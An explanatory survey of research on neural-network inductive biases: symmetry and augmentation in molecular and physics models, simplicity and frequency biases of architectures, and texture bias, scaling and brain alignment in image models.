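Data augmentation, which adds transformed copies of the examples to the training set, can sometimes match built-in symmetry. Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2021), in *Learning with invariances in random features and kernel models*, studied inputs with many dimensions, such as a row of d pixels whose label does not change under cyclic shifts. An ordinary kernel method needs more than about d² examples to fit a quadratic target, while an invariant one needs more than about d. For 1,000 pixels, that is about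 a million examples versus a thousand. Training the ordinary method on all the shifted copies gives exactly the same predictions as the invariant method. Averaging its predictions over the shifts after training, however, removes only a negligible share of the error. This is compatible with the result of Elesedy and Zaidi, since averaging never hurts when the task is symmetric.

### The case for leaving symmetry out

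The computer scientist Richard Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* is a standard reference for the opposing view. *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (Ngo and Ravanbakhsh, 2025) summarises its argument that models with hand-coded structure often lose in the long run because larger models can learn the same structure on their own.

*Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) reports that the developers of two molecular systems found no benefit in equivariant architectures and used data augmentation instead. One system generates the shapes of small molecules. The other, AlphaFold 3 (2024), predicts the structures of proteins and the molecules they bind. AlphaFold 3's predecessor contained equivariant layers, but the two versions also differ in other ways, so AlphaFold 3's success does not show the effect of symmetry alone.

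Some symmetries are much easier to learn than others. In *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026) estimated how many transformed copies of an atomic structure a network would need to learn each symmetry. They assumed that the network has to see atoms at intervals of about 0.1 ångström (a hundred-billionth of a metre).

| Symmetry | Estimated copies per structure |
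|---|---|
| Mirror inversion | 2 |
| Rotation, with atoms up to 4 ångström away | about 20,000 |
| Shifts within a repeating cell 10 ångström wide | about 1,000,000 |
| Permutations of 30 neighbouring atoms | 30!, or about 3 × 10³² |

The figure for rotations is probably too low, because it counts the directions in which the farthest atom can lie but not the rotations about that direction. However, large datasets already contain many similar groups of atoms in different orientations, which supply some of the rotated copies. The table helps explain why designers of "unconstrained" molecular networks usually drop rotational symmetry but keep symmetry under permutations and shifts.

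### A better constant or a better exponent?

Researchers often find that a network's error falls as a power of the compute used to train it. This scaling law has the form L = F/C^γ, where L is the error, C is the number of arithmetic operations, and F and γ are fitted to experiments. If built-in symmetry only lowers F, it reduces the error by the same factor at every amount of compute. If it raises γ, the advantage grows with compute.

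Brehmer and colleagues found that built-in symmetry gave a better constant. Their models predicted how three to ten rigid objects move and collide, given the objects' positions at two moments. The symmetry in this task is exact, so rotating the whole scene, including the direction of gravity, rotates the correct answer with it. They compared a standard transformer with a Geometric Algebra Transformer, a similar design that is equivariant to rotations, reflections and shifts in space.

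With practically unlimited data, the equivariant transformer had about half the error of the standard one at each compute budget between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁹ operations. The fitted laws for error as a function of compute C were 1.03/C^0.268 for the standard transformer and 0.14/C^0.236 for the equivariant one, and the 95 per cent confidence intervals for the two exponents overlap almost entirely. By its fitted law, the standard transformer would need about 13 times as much compute to match the equivariant one.

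Counting operations may overstate this advantage. Networks with the same operation count could differ up to tenfold in training time, and the equivariant transformer used the hardware less fully because it performs many small operations. In the worst case, its slower training would cancel most of the factor of 13.

Brehmer and colleagues also fixed the compute at 10¹⁸ operations and varied the amount of unique data by five orders of magnitude. With little data, the equivariant network performed far better than the standard one. Augmentation, which randomly rotates each scene, closed this gap when training lasted for thousands of epochs (passes through the data). It made no difference in a single pass, when each scene appeared only once.

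Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found a better exponent for networks that learn interatomic potentials, functions that give the energy of an arrangement of atoms and the force on each atom. Rotating a molecule leaves its energy unchanged and rotates the forces. They trained four kinds of message-passing network on up to 34 million molecular samples, in a single pass, and tested them on 27,000 others. The last column of the table is calculated from the compute exponent γ, because halving the error takes 2^(1/γ) times the compute.

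| Network | Treatment of rotations | Data exponent | Model-size exponent | Compute exponent γ | Constant F | Compute needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain message passing | unconstrained | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.142 | 0.928 | 132 times |
| EGNN | equivariant vectors | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.173 | 0.775 | 55 times |
| GemNet-OC | invariant distances and angles | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.255 | 0.488 | 15 times |
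| eSEN | equivariant higher-order tensors | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.403 | 0.703 | 6 times |

Halving the plain network's constant from 0.928 to 0.464, without changing its exponent, would halve its error at every compute budget. eSEN's lead over the original plain network grows with compute, from a factor of 1.3 at C = 1 to 4.4 at C = 100 and 15 at C = 10,000, where C is in units of 10¹⁵ operations. The improved plain network would therefore beat eSEN at C = 1, with an error of 0.46 against 0.70, but would be behind at C = 100 (0.24 against 0.11) and further behind at C = 10,000 (0.13 against 0.017). The ranking of the exponents was similar when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured compute in hours on identical hardware, so slower operations did not cancel the gain.

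Symmetry alone probably does not explain these exponents. EGNN, GemNet-OC and eSEN all build in rotational symmetry, yet their compute exponents range from 0.173 to 0.403, and the difference between no constraint and EGNN is small by comparison. Raising eSEN's tensor order from two to four also improved the exponent, although eSEN is equivariant at either order. Higher-order tensors describe the directions of neighbouring atoms in finer detail, and GemNet-OC combines information from four atoms in each message. The study therefore supports building in a detailed geometric description that respects the symmetry, which is a stronger bias than symmetry alone.

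The formula of Tahmasebi and Jegelka also suggests that the dimensions removed by symmetry do not fully explain the improvement. A molecule of 30 atoms has 90 coordinates, and rotations remove only three dimensions. For a target of smoothness s = 90, the predicted exponent would rise from 0.667 to 0.674, far less than the observed rise in the data exponent from 0.31 to 0.75. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh make the same point about dimensions and call for a theory that explains their results.

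They also tried to teach the plain network the symmetry by adding a penalty to its training objective for errors on five randomly rotated copies of each molecule. The data exponent rose slightly, but the model-size exponent fell and the compute exponent did not change. Since each example required about six times as much compute, the network performed worse for a given amount of compute. They could test only one such penalty at scale, so other versions may do better.

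Augmentation did help when the plain network trained on 1 per cent of the data for 100 epochs. Without it, the network began to overfit and departed from its scaling law. Random rotations prevented this and restored a compute exponent of about 0.14. The rotated copies thus worked like fresh data, but the network still did not match eSEN's exponent, and the gap between the two networks continued to widen.

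### Successes of unconstrained networks on molecules

Engineers have built competitive molecular networks without built-in rotational symmetry. *Orb* (2024) presents a potential that learns approximate symmetry through data augmentation. At its release, it led Matbench Discovery, a public benchmark for predicting which materials are stable, and ran two to six times faster than its closest competitors. Its developers accept that an equivariant model describes atomic forces better in principle, but they deny that the best learned potential must therefore be equivariant. *Orb-v3* (2025) reports that the fastest versions of the next generation are often more than ten times faster than alternatives and use an eighth of the memory.

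These models are still graph networks. In *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*, Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025) removed the graph as well. They gave a standard transformer the type and coordinates of every atom and let attention connect all atoms to one another. A version with a billion weights was competitive with a six-million-weight eSEN in how accurately it predicted energies and forces, using the same four million training structures and the same number of operations. It also trained and ran faster, because current chips and software suit the large, regular operations of a transformer.

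The transformer learned some of the locality that designers usually build in. In its early layers, attention between two atoms fell roughly as the inverse square of their distance and dropped off at around 6 to 12 ångström, close to the cutoffs engineers choose by hand for graph networks. Kreiman and colleagues checked this on artificial data in which the energy between two atoms at distance r was 1/r, 1/r² or 1/r⁴. The exponent of the attention's decay closely tracked the true exponent in rank (R² = 0.98), and its value came closer to the true one with more data and larger models.

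Bigi and colleagues tested PET, an unconstrained transformer-based network, on large collections of materials. They concluded that such networks can be more accurate and faster than constrained ones when the training set is large, although they often need more epochs because they have to learn the symmetries from the data.

### Why the studies disagree

Findings conflict most sharply on eSEN, a network with built-in symmetry. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found that its lead over an unconstrained network grows quickly with compute, but Kreiman and colleagues roughly matched its performance with an unconstrained network at equal compute.

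The two studies used very different unconstrained networks. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh used plain message passing because standard transformers were unstable in their experiments, and their network got worse as they added layers, while the equivariant ones improved. Kreiman and colleagues stabilised a transformer by training it in two stages, first on coordinates, energies and forces sorted into bins and then on the exact values. The exponent of 0.142 therefore applies to one unconstrained design and one training method, and a better design without built-in symmetry could have a better exponent.

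The comparison by Kreiman and colleagues covers only a single budget and a small version of eSEN, so it cannot show whether the two error curves have different slopes. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found that compute is best spent by enlarging the model and the dataset together, so a larger eSEN might have performed better.

The number of epochs matters too. In a single epoch, a network is trained on each molecule in only one orientation, so it has little opportunity to learn that orientation is irrelevant. The successes of PET and the augmented transformer of Brehmer and colleagues came after multiple epochs of training. But repetition cannot be the whole explanation, because the gap to eSEN kept growing over 100 epochs of training with augmentation.

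Brehmer and colleagues compared the most closely matched architectures, two transformers that differ mainly in their symmetry, and found that the symmetric one had a constant advantage of about a factor of two in error. This is the best available estimate of what exact symmetry contributes alone, although it comes from one task and stops at 10¹⁹ operations. For a user with a fixed amount of time on a particular chip, a tenfold gain in speed may matter more than a factor of two in error. Speed can be decisive in a long simulation, which calls the network at every step.

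All these tasks have exact symmetries, so the results provide little evidence about tasks such as digit recognition, where the symmetry is only approximate. None of the main comparisons removes built-in symmetry altogether. Brehmer and colleagues' standard transformer still respects permutation symmetry, and so does Kreiman and colleagues' transformer in its final stage of training.

### Do unconstrained networks learn the symmetry?

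A network can predict well on average without respecting the symmetry, so researchers also measure the symmetry directly. One method is to rotate the input, run the network, rotate the output back and compare it with the original output. The Lie derivative, which Gruver and colleagues proposed as a measure of learned equivariance in 2022, does this for infinitely small transformations. If Rₜ is a rotation by angle t about some axis, it is the rate of change of

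Rₜ⁻¹ f(Rₜx)

at t = 0. If this rate is zero for every input and every axis, the network f is equivariant to all rotations. The same idea can serve in training. As *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) describes, Orb-v3 has a penalty on the change in energy under an infinitesimal rotation. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh tried a similar penalty but could not get stable training with it.

Kreiman and colleagues tested a transformer on full rotations by comparing the forces it predicted for a rotated molecule with the rotated forces it predicted for the original. The average cosine similarity was above 0.99 on their validation set. A cosine of 0.99 corresponds to an angle of about eight degrees, so the symmetry is good but not exact. They also added position codes, which gave the atoms an artificial order. Shuffling the atoms then changed the predicted energy by less than 5 per cent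 of the model's ordinary error, so the transformer had largely learned to ignore the order.

*Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2026) applies a stricter test of equivariance to many published potentials. Networks with built-in rotational symmetry score above 0.98, mostly 1.000, while PET, Orb and a third unconstrained family score near zero. These scores are not directly comparable to the cosine similarity of Kreiman and colleagues, which is a different measure applied to different models, so a score near zero does not mean that a network's forces point in random directions. It does show that current unconstrained potentials have not learned the symmetry as precisely as networks that have it built in. The suggested remedy is more training on rotated copies, but Orb was already trained with augmentation.

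Small deviations from exact symmetry often do little harm. Bigi and colleagues found that relaxing a crystal to its lowest-energy shape with PET could slightly break its symmetry, and that software for classifying crystals then needed a looser threshold to recognise that symmetry. Many standard quantum-mechanical calculations introduce similar errors because they represent space on a fixed grid.

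It is less certain whether learned symmetry holds for unfamiliar inputs. For shifts in space, there is a clear reason to expect failure: a network that has learned to ignore position within one range of coordinates has no training examples outside it. For rotations, augmentation can cover every orientation, so the risk lies in unfamiliar molecules, which the network has not seen in any orientation. Kreiman and colleagues found competitive prediction errors on molecular compositions that were absent from training. But accuracy on new molecules does not show how much of the remaining error comes from broken symmetry, and the study's average similarity could hide large deviations on the least familiar structures.

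Averaging predictions over many rotations reduces the deviation for any molecule, familiar or not, but requires running the network once for each rotation. For simulations of moving atoms, Bigi and colleagues recommend turning the whole system to a new random orientation at every time step, which takes less computation and keeps the errors from building up in one direction.

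## What preferences do architectures have that nobody designed?

A designer who builds a symmetry into a network knows which distinctions it will lose. Architectures also have preferences that nobody chose, which follow from how their weights combine. For example, a multilayer perceptron has no built-in symmetry between its inputs, but with random weights it computes some functions billions of times more often than others.

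### Drawing weights at random

Many different settings of a network's weights give the same function. To see how much of the weight space gives each function, we can repeatedly draw the weights at random and record which function the network computes. The share of draws that give a function f is its probability P(f) before any training.

The smallest useful case is a threshold unit on two bits, which outputs yes if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above zero and no otherwise. It can compute 14 of the 16 yes/no functions on two bits. The exceptions are exclusive-or, which is yes when exactly one bit is one, and its opposite, which is yes when the bits are equal. Exclusive-or requires w₁ + b and w₂ + b to be above zero, so their sum, w₁ + w₂ + 2b, must be above zero. It also requires b and w₁ + w₂ + b to be zero or less, which is impossible because these two have the same sum. The unit cannot compute the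 opposite function for the same reason.

The other 14 functions are not equally likely. The table gives their shares when w₁, w₂ and b come independently from the same normal distribution with mean zero.

| Function | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Always no; always yes | 27.7% each |
| Copy one bit, or give its opposite (four functions) | 4.8% each |
| "Or" (yes unless both bits are zero) and its opposite | 4.2% each |
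| Yes for 10 only, yes for 01 only, and their opposites | 3.5% each |
| "And" (yes only if both bits are one) and its opposite | 1.5% each |

*Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (Mingard, Skalse and colleagues, 2019) proves that if a unit has n input bits, no constant b, and weights that are as likely to be positive as negative, the number of inputs that get a yes is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1. For seven bits, "always no" has a probability of 1 in 128, whereas a uniform choice among all functions would give it 1 in 2¹²⁸. All the functions with exactly 64 yes answers share another 1 in 128. The proof fixes the sizes of the weights, varies their signs, and shows that each of the 2ⁿ combinations of signs gives a different number of yes answers.

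### A bound on seven bits

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, ran the same kind of experiment on a network with seven input bits and two hidden layers of 40 units. Its nonlinearity was ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Seven bits allow 128 inputs and 2¹²⁸ functions (about 3 × 10³⁸), almost all of which this network can compute.

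Across as many as ten billion draws, the r-th most common function had a probability of about 1/(89r). The most common function made up about 1 per cent of the draws, and the hundredth most common about 0.01 per cent. If the pattern holds for all the functions, their probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude.

The common functions were all simple in a specific sense. Writing a function's 128 outputs in a row gives a string, and Lempel-Ziv compression, which looks for repeated pieces, gives an estimate K(f) of the string's complexity. Valle Pérez and colleagues explained the pattern with a bound from algorithmic information theory,

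P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + c),

where a and c depend on the network but not on the function. If a = 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the highest probability that a function can have.

The bound sets only an upper limit, so complex functions must be rare, but simple functions may be rare too. It describes the form a bias would take but doesn't prove that a network has one. The same bound fits maps that have nothing to do with learning, such as the one from an RNA sequence to its folded shape. Details of the architecture enter only through the two constants, so the bound is of little use for telling architectures apart.

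### How strong the preference has to be

Complex functions vastly outnumber simple ones, since the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each function has a probability proportional to 2^(−K), the two factors cancel, and a random draw is about equally likely to land at any level of complexity. If the preference for simplicity is slightly weaker, with probabilities proportional to 2^(−0.9K), a random draw is about a thousand times more likely to land at complexity K + 100 bits than at K.

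In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) tested whether this matters for trained networks. They used tanh, an S-shaped nonlinearity that levels off for large inputs, because its preference for simplicity weakens as the random weights get larger. When the weights had a standard deviation of 1, all levels of complexity were about equally likely. At a standard deviation of 8, the simplest functions were still around 10²⁵ times more likely than the average function, but most of the functions drawn were complex.

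They then trained both versions on 64 of the 128 inputs until neither made errors, and tested them on the other 64. The version with larger initial weights did much worse on simple targets, and both did badly on very complex ones.

Mingard and colleagues also used the random draws to predict how complex the trained networks would be. A function that is wrong on a share ε of all inputs fits m random examples with probability (1 − ε)^m, or about 0.1 per cent for ε = 0.1 and m = 64. They averaged this probability over the best few functions at each level of complexity, then multiplied it by the probability that a random network has that complexity. The result closely matched the complexities found in 1,000 training runs. For this small task, most of the preference for simplicity is present before training starts. The full calculation is infeasible for handwritten digits and small photographs,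 where they could show only that larger initial weights and more layers were associated with higher error.

### Which components favour slow variation

Teney and colleagues looked for the source of the preference in the network's components. They gave random networks two continuous inputs and computed the output at every point of a grid, producing a greyscale image. Their main measure of complexity was the average frequency in the image's Fourier transform, weighted by the strength of each wave, so fine speckle scores higher than a smooth gradient. Two other measures, the image's compressibility and the order of the polynomials needed to describe it, gave closely correlated results.

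| Component | Effect on the frequency of random networks |
|---|---|
| ReLU | low at any depth and weight size |
| GELU and Swish (smooth relatives of ReLU) | low, rising slightly with depth and weight size |
| Tanh, Gaussian and sine | rises steeply with depth and weight size |
| Layer normalisation | removes the effect of weight size |
| Residual connections | keep it low at any depth |
| Multiplying internal signals together | raises it, more so with depth and large weights |
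| Number of units per layer | none |

The effect of weight size depends on the architecture. Doubling the weights and constant of a ReLU unit doubles its output without changing the shape of its curve, but doing the same to a tanh unit makes its S-curve steeper, and a stack of steep curves can produce rapid changes in the output. Layer normalisation cancels the doubling because it rescales each layer's activity to a mean of zero and a variance of one. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so part of the signal bypasses the nonlinearity.

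In a transformer, attention raises the frequency of the function the network computes by multiplying internal signals, while layer normalisation and residual connections lower it. In an untrained GPT-2, an early language model, replacing the usual GELU activation function with ReLU made the generated sequences more compressible, and replacing it with tanh or sine made them less compressible.

Not all neural networks prefer low frequencies. To show this, Teney and colleagues built a one-layer network whose units are sine waves of fixed frequencies, one for each wave in the Fourier transform. With random weights, it produces something like white noise. Gradient descent can train this network, but it is useless in practice because it fills the gaps between its training examples with noise.

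### When the target is complex

The usual preference hurts generalization when the correct function varies quickly. One of Teney and colleagues' tasks was to add several integers between 0 and 15, divide the sum by M, and answer yes if the remainder is at most M/2. A smaller M makes the answer alternate faster as the sum grows. A ReLU perceptron learned the task for M = 10. For M = 7 and M = 4, it fitted the training set perfectly but failed on new inputs.

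Some networks with other nonlinearities learned all three versions once the experimenters multiplied the input to each nonlinearity by a suitable constant. The best constant was larger for the faster versions, as expected if the network's preferred frequency has to match the target's. Certain nonlinearities failed with every constant, however, so matching was not enough.

A preference for simplicity can also lead a network to the wrong feature. In another task, the label matched both a handwritten digit and the intensity of a coloured band beside it. Networks with a strong preference for low complexity relied on the colour. Accuracy on the digit was highest at a moderate level of complexity and lower at either extreme.

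### Directions in which a network barely changes

Architectures also have undesigned preferences that frequency does not capture. In *Geometric Inductive Biases of Deep Networks*, Movahedi, Orvieto and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2024) train networks to separate two classes of points that form concentric circles on a plane. The plane lies in a high-dimensional space, and in every other direction the points vary only by random noise. A multilayer perceptron with a single, sufficiently wide hidden layer learns to separate the circles however the plane is oriented, but ResNet18, a much larger convolutional network with residual connections, seldom does so when the orientation is random.

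An architecture can make a network more sensitive to some patterns of pixel changes than to others. A linear shift-invariant network, for example, responds only to average brightness. On a ring of four pixels, brightening all four changes its output, but brightening the first and third while darkening the other two by the same amount has no effect, whatever the weights. Nonlinear networks can respond to more than average brightness, but they can still be far more sensitive to some patterns than to others.

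Movahedi and colleagues measure this with a matrix G, the average of ggᵀ over random initial weights and random inputs, where g is the gradient of the output with respect to the input. For a direction u of length one, uᵀGu is the mean squared sensitivity of the output along u. They argue that early in training G changes roughly in proportion to

G S G,

where S holds the variances and covariances of the training inputs. If G and S are both diagonal, a direction with the value γ in G and the value s in S changes at a rate proportional to γ²s. A direction with a tenth of the value in G thus changes a hundredth as fast.

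In a multilayer perceptron, G has the same value in every direction, so the data alone determine which directions change. Convolution and pooling make G uneven. LeNet, an early convolutional network without residual connections, also has an uneven G, so residual connections are not needed for this unevenness.

Movahedi and colleagues proved the formula for very wide perceptrons with one hidden layer and very wide linear convolutional networks with pooling. For other architectures it is a conjecture. They also hypothesise that directions with little weight in G change very little throughout training, which they call the geometric invariance hypothesis. Their experiments support both the conjecture and the hypothesis. In one experiment, they labelled photographs by artificial rules that each depended on a single direction. Two convolutional networks and a vision transformer fitted every training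 set perfectly, but their accuracy on new photographs fell as the rule moved to weaker directions, and fell sooner for wavy rules than for straight ones. These networks had no normalisation layers, which standard versions usually include.

### Architecture or optimiser?

Random networks have not been trained, so gradient descent cannot be the source of their preference for simplicity. It could still be the main reason why trained networks generalise. Valle Pérez and colleagues tested this on seven-bit functions by comparing how often two variants of gradient descent found a function with how often random sampling would find it among the functions that fit the training set. The frequencies agreed closely, with some scatter. Plain stochastic gradient descent could not be included because it never reached zero training error.

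Teney and colleagues discuss an experiment by Chiang and colleagues, who searched for weights without using gradients and found networks that generalised as often as those trained by gradient descent. The result also holds for a different training objective, but not for the network made of fixed sine waves. In another test, they took an architecture that favours simple functions and started gradient descent from weights that gave a complex one. Training did not end in a complex function, so the architecture seems to matter more than the complexity of the starting point.

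In the tanh experiment, the preference depends on both the architecture and the initial weights. Mingard and colleagues describe their random draws as measuring the architecture, but they kept the architecture fixed and varied the size of the initial weights. With ReLU, that size hardly matters, so it is fair to attribute the preference to the architecture.

The optimiser probably contributes more in large networks. Mingard and colleagues accept that gradient descent may add useful biases of its own, and they expect it to be responsible for feature learning, in which a network reshapes its representation to suit the task. They think this helps explain why neural networks succeed on large datasets, and they suspect that much of the recent progress in language models comes from the optimiser's biases. They offer no experiment to support this, and nobody can count the functions of a network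 that large.

The failure on tilted planes cannot be divided between the architecture and gradient descent, because the architecture determines which directions start out weak and gradient descent then changes the network slowly along them. Movahedi and colleagues did not test whether a search without gradients would find the circles.

### Simple in which language?

Sterkenburg and colleagues' objection that simplicity depends on the description language applies to all these results. In theory the choice of language has a limited effect, because switching between general programming languages changes the length of the shortest program by at most a fixed amount, the length of a translator. But for a 128-bit string, that amount can be larger than the differences being compared. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that several practical measures of simplicity correlated but differed on particular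 functions, and left open which one best captures the regularities of real data.

Even the two-bit unit computes "or" nearly three times as often as "and", although both are equally short in logic. The functions become equally likely if the two values of each bit are written as −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1.

For convolutional networks, simplicity depends partly on direction. Movahedi and colleagues trained networks on classes that either a straight-line rule or a circular one could separate. When both rules lay in strong directions, the networks used the straight line. As the straight-line rule was moved into weaker directions, the networks came to rely on the circle. A ranking by shape alone would have wrongly predicted that they would keep using the straight line, which is the simpler shape in any direction.

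Common architectures share some preferences. Perceptrons with ReLU or GELU, residual networks and, judging by tests on GPT-2, transformers all favour low-frequency functions. With 10,000 training examples, Valle Pérez and colleagues found similar errors for a convolutional and a fully connected network, at 2.3 and 3.1 per cent when sorting digits into two classes and 32.0 and 34.1 per cent when sorting photographs into two classes. But the perceptron, unlike ResNet18, treats all orientations of a plane alike, so a rule that is simple for one can be complex for the other.

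Selection may also partly explain the preferences that architectures share. Teney and colleagues suggest that ReLU, residual connections and layer normalisation became popular because researchers kept the designs that worked on real data, where low-complexity patterns are common. If so, current architectures are alike because of the problems people wanted to solve, and a network designed for rapidly varying targets would be unlikely to share their preferences.

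## Do image models with different architectures learn different things?

Photographs are the best-studied material for comparing what architectures learn, because researchers have trained convolutional networks, transformers and perceptrons on the same large collections. A vision transformer treats each photograph as a sequence of square patches. The standard collection, ImageNet, has over a million photographs in 1,000 categories. If architecture largely determined which abstractions a network learns, the three designs should classify the same photographs by noticeably different properties.

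### Texture and shape

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested the long-held, common view that convolutional networks recognise objects by their shape, combining edges into parts and parts into whole objects. They used style transfer, which repaints one image in the texture of another, to make 1,280 pictures whose shape and texture belong to different objects, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They showed these pictures to people and to four convolutional networks. The table counts only answers that matched either the shape or the texture.

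| Viewer | Answers that matched the shape |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

The preference for texture depended on the training images, not on convolution alone. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the category, and trained a new ResNet-50 on the repainted images. Although the architecture was unchanged, the new network's share of shape answers was 81 per cent.

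A network can classify many ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly using texture. A modified ResNet-50 that could only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right category among its top five guesses for 70 per cent of them, compared with 92.9 per cent for the normal version. On the repainted photographs, the restricted network scored 10 per cent and the normal one 79 per cent.

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, investigated which part of training makes networks prefer texture to shape. Data augmentation had by far the largest effect. Standard training uses random crops, some as small as 8 per cent of the photograph, which often cut off an object's outline. Distorting the colours and adding blur and noise raised ResNet-50's share of shape answers from 19.5 to 36.1 per cent. Adding larger crops raised it to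 48.7 per cent, and stronger distortions with longer training raised it to 62.2 per cent. Over the same series of changes, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.6 to 71.1 per cent.

The training objective and the architecture both had smaller effects. Training a network to identify a picture's orientation instead of naming the object raised the share of shape answers from 21.9 to 32.3 per cent in ResNet-50 and from 29.8 to 47.0 per cent in AlexNet. SimCLR, which trains a network to represent differently altered copies of a picture similarly, reached 37.0 per cent in ResNet-50. But an ordinary classifier trained with the same alterations reached 40.4 per cent, so SimCLR's advantage probably came from the altered pictures. Replacing convolution with local attention made little difference (20.2 against 23.2 per cent).

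A network can also learn more than its answers show. Hermann and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the activity of AlexNet's last convolutional layer. It identified the shape in 77.9 per cent of the pictures whose shape and texture conflicted, and the texture in 65.6 per cent. That layer therefore contained information about shape, but the later layers made less use of it.

Later work has made the original finding less clear-cut. Kalischek, Daudt and colleagues (2022), in *BiasBed*, found that some published remedies for texture bias have no statistically significant effect. Burgert and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, objected to tests that force a model to choose between two conflicting cues. They weakened shape, texture and colour separately and concluded that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape, and that newer architectures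 and training methods reduce this dependence. What the earlier experiments called texture may therefore have included small pieces of outline. Researchers are also still studying architectural remedies, such as spacing out the positions that a pooling layer compares (*Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, 2026).

### Accuracy at large scale

*A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) introduced ConvNeXt, a modernised convolutional network that competed well with the leading vision transformers of the time. This result cast doubt on the view, which many researchers had drawn from the success of vision transformers, that models with weaker built-in biases perform better once there is enough data.

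In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) then trained NFNet, an older convolutional design, on about four billion labelled images before adapting it to ImageNet. They compared its performance with published results for transformers trained on a similar collection of about three billion images.

| Network | Type | Pre-training, in thousands of core hours on Google's TPU-v4 chips | ImageNet accuracy |
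|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | convolutional | 110 | 90.3% |
| ViT-g/14 | transformer | 120 | 90.2% |
| SoViT-400m/14 | transformer | 130 | 90.3% |
| ViT-G/14 | transformer | 280 | 90.45% |

The table shows that the convolutional network had not fallen behind at this scale. It can't be used to determine which design is slightly more efficient, because the hours are estimates and NFNet was designed for this type of chip.

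Multilayer perceptrons are a harder test because they have no bias designed for images. In *Scaling MLPs*, Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann (2023) trained versions with residual connections and layer normalisation on standard sets of photographs, with and without prior training on 12 million other images.

| Network | Prior training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
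| Perceptron | none | 75.4% | 50.4% | 31.2% | 31.7% |
| Perceptron | 12 million images | 94.2% | 80.0% | 69.9% | 43.3% |
| ResNet18 | none | 93.2% | 75.6% | 68.9% | 69.7% |

With the extra images, the perceptron overtook a small convolutional network on three of the four sets. The convolutional network had no extra images, which favours the perceptron, but the perceptron was at a disadvantage because its ImageNet photographs were reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. Bachmann and colleagues suspect that perceptrons have difficulty making fine distinctions between categories.

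Augmentation also had a large effect here. A smaller perceptron reached 76.4 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-100 when its prior training included cropped, mirrored and blended images, and 43.0 per cent when it did not. Cropping and mirroring teach a network that an object keeps its category when it moves or faces the other way. The perceptron therefore got from its training data some of the bias that its architecture lacked.

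Models with similar accuracy can learn different abstractions, even when they share an architecture. Accuracy alone therefore cannot show whether different architectures learn the same things. Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with SimCLR's image alterations, and it scored 76.3 per cent on ImageNet, compared with 75.8 per cent for the ordinary version. But it classified images by shape nearly twice as often.

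### Comparisons with brains

One way to compare what image models learn is to measure how well each model predicts activity in a brain. Researchers show the same pictures to the model and a person or animal, and fit a linear regression that predicts the brain's responses from the model's internal activity. They test the regression on pictures they left out of the fit.

In *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation in brains and machines*, Conwell and colleagues (2024) tested how well 224 networks predicted activity in scans of the human visual cortex. They compared networks that differed mainly in architecture, in objective or in training images. Convolutional networks and transformers predicted brain activity almost equally well when the other factors matched, and so did networks with different objectives. The training images made the largest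 and most consistent difference.

Other experiments confirm that the choice of images matters. *An ecologically motivated image dataset for deep learning yields better models* tested ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million photographs whose categories reflect the objects that matter to people. Networks trained on it explained more of the predictable activity in higher visual cortex, by up to 12 percentage points for AlexNet and 9 for another network. A smaller dataset can also work better than a larger one. In *How well do models of visual cortex generalize*, two architectures predicted neurons best after training on ImageNet's one million photographs, and less well after training on 3.5 billion photographs from Instagram.

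The evidence on objectives is less settled. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) compares networks with the same architecture and training data. A network in which each stage is trained separately on its own objective predicts activity in three visual areas better than a network trained in the usual way to name objects.

Kazemian, Elmoznino and Bonner (2025) reached a very different result about architecture in *Convolutional architectures are cortex-aligned de novo*. They left the networks' weights random and trained only the regression that predicted brain recordings from the networks' activations. ScienceBlog's *Brain-Like AI Emerges Without Training Data in New Study* reports that some wide convolutional networks predicted recordings from monkeys and humans almost as well as classic pre-trained ones. The successful networks pooled the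 image onto progressively coarser grids while adding more filters at each position. The same changes did little to improve predictions from other architectures.

Both results can hold because Kazemian and colleagues measured networks before training, while Conwell and colleagues measured them after it. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024) show how the two fit together in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*. They trained over 600 networks from scratch on different amounts of data and compared them with recordings from the brains of primates. Two families of convolutional networks, ResNet and EfficientNet, already matched the recordings fairly well before training and improved steadily. Vision transformers and ConvNeXt started lower and needed many more images before they began to improve. With enough data, all the families reached similar scores, so the architecture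 had a large effect on where the networks started and a small one on where they ended.

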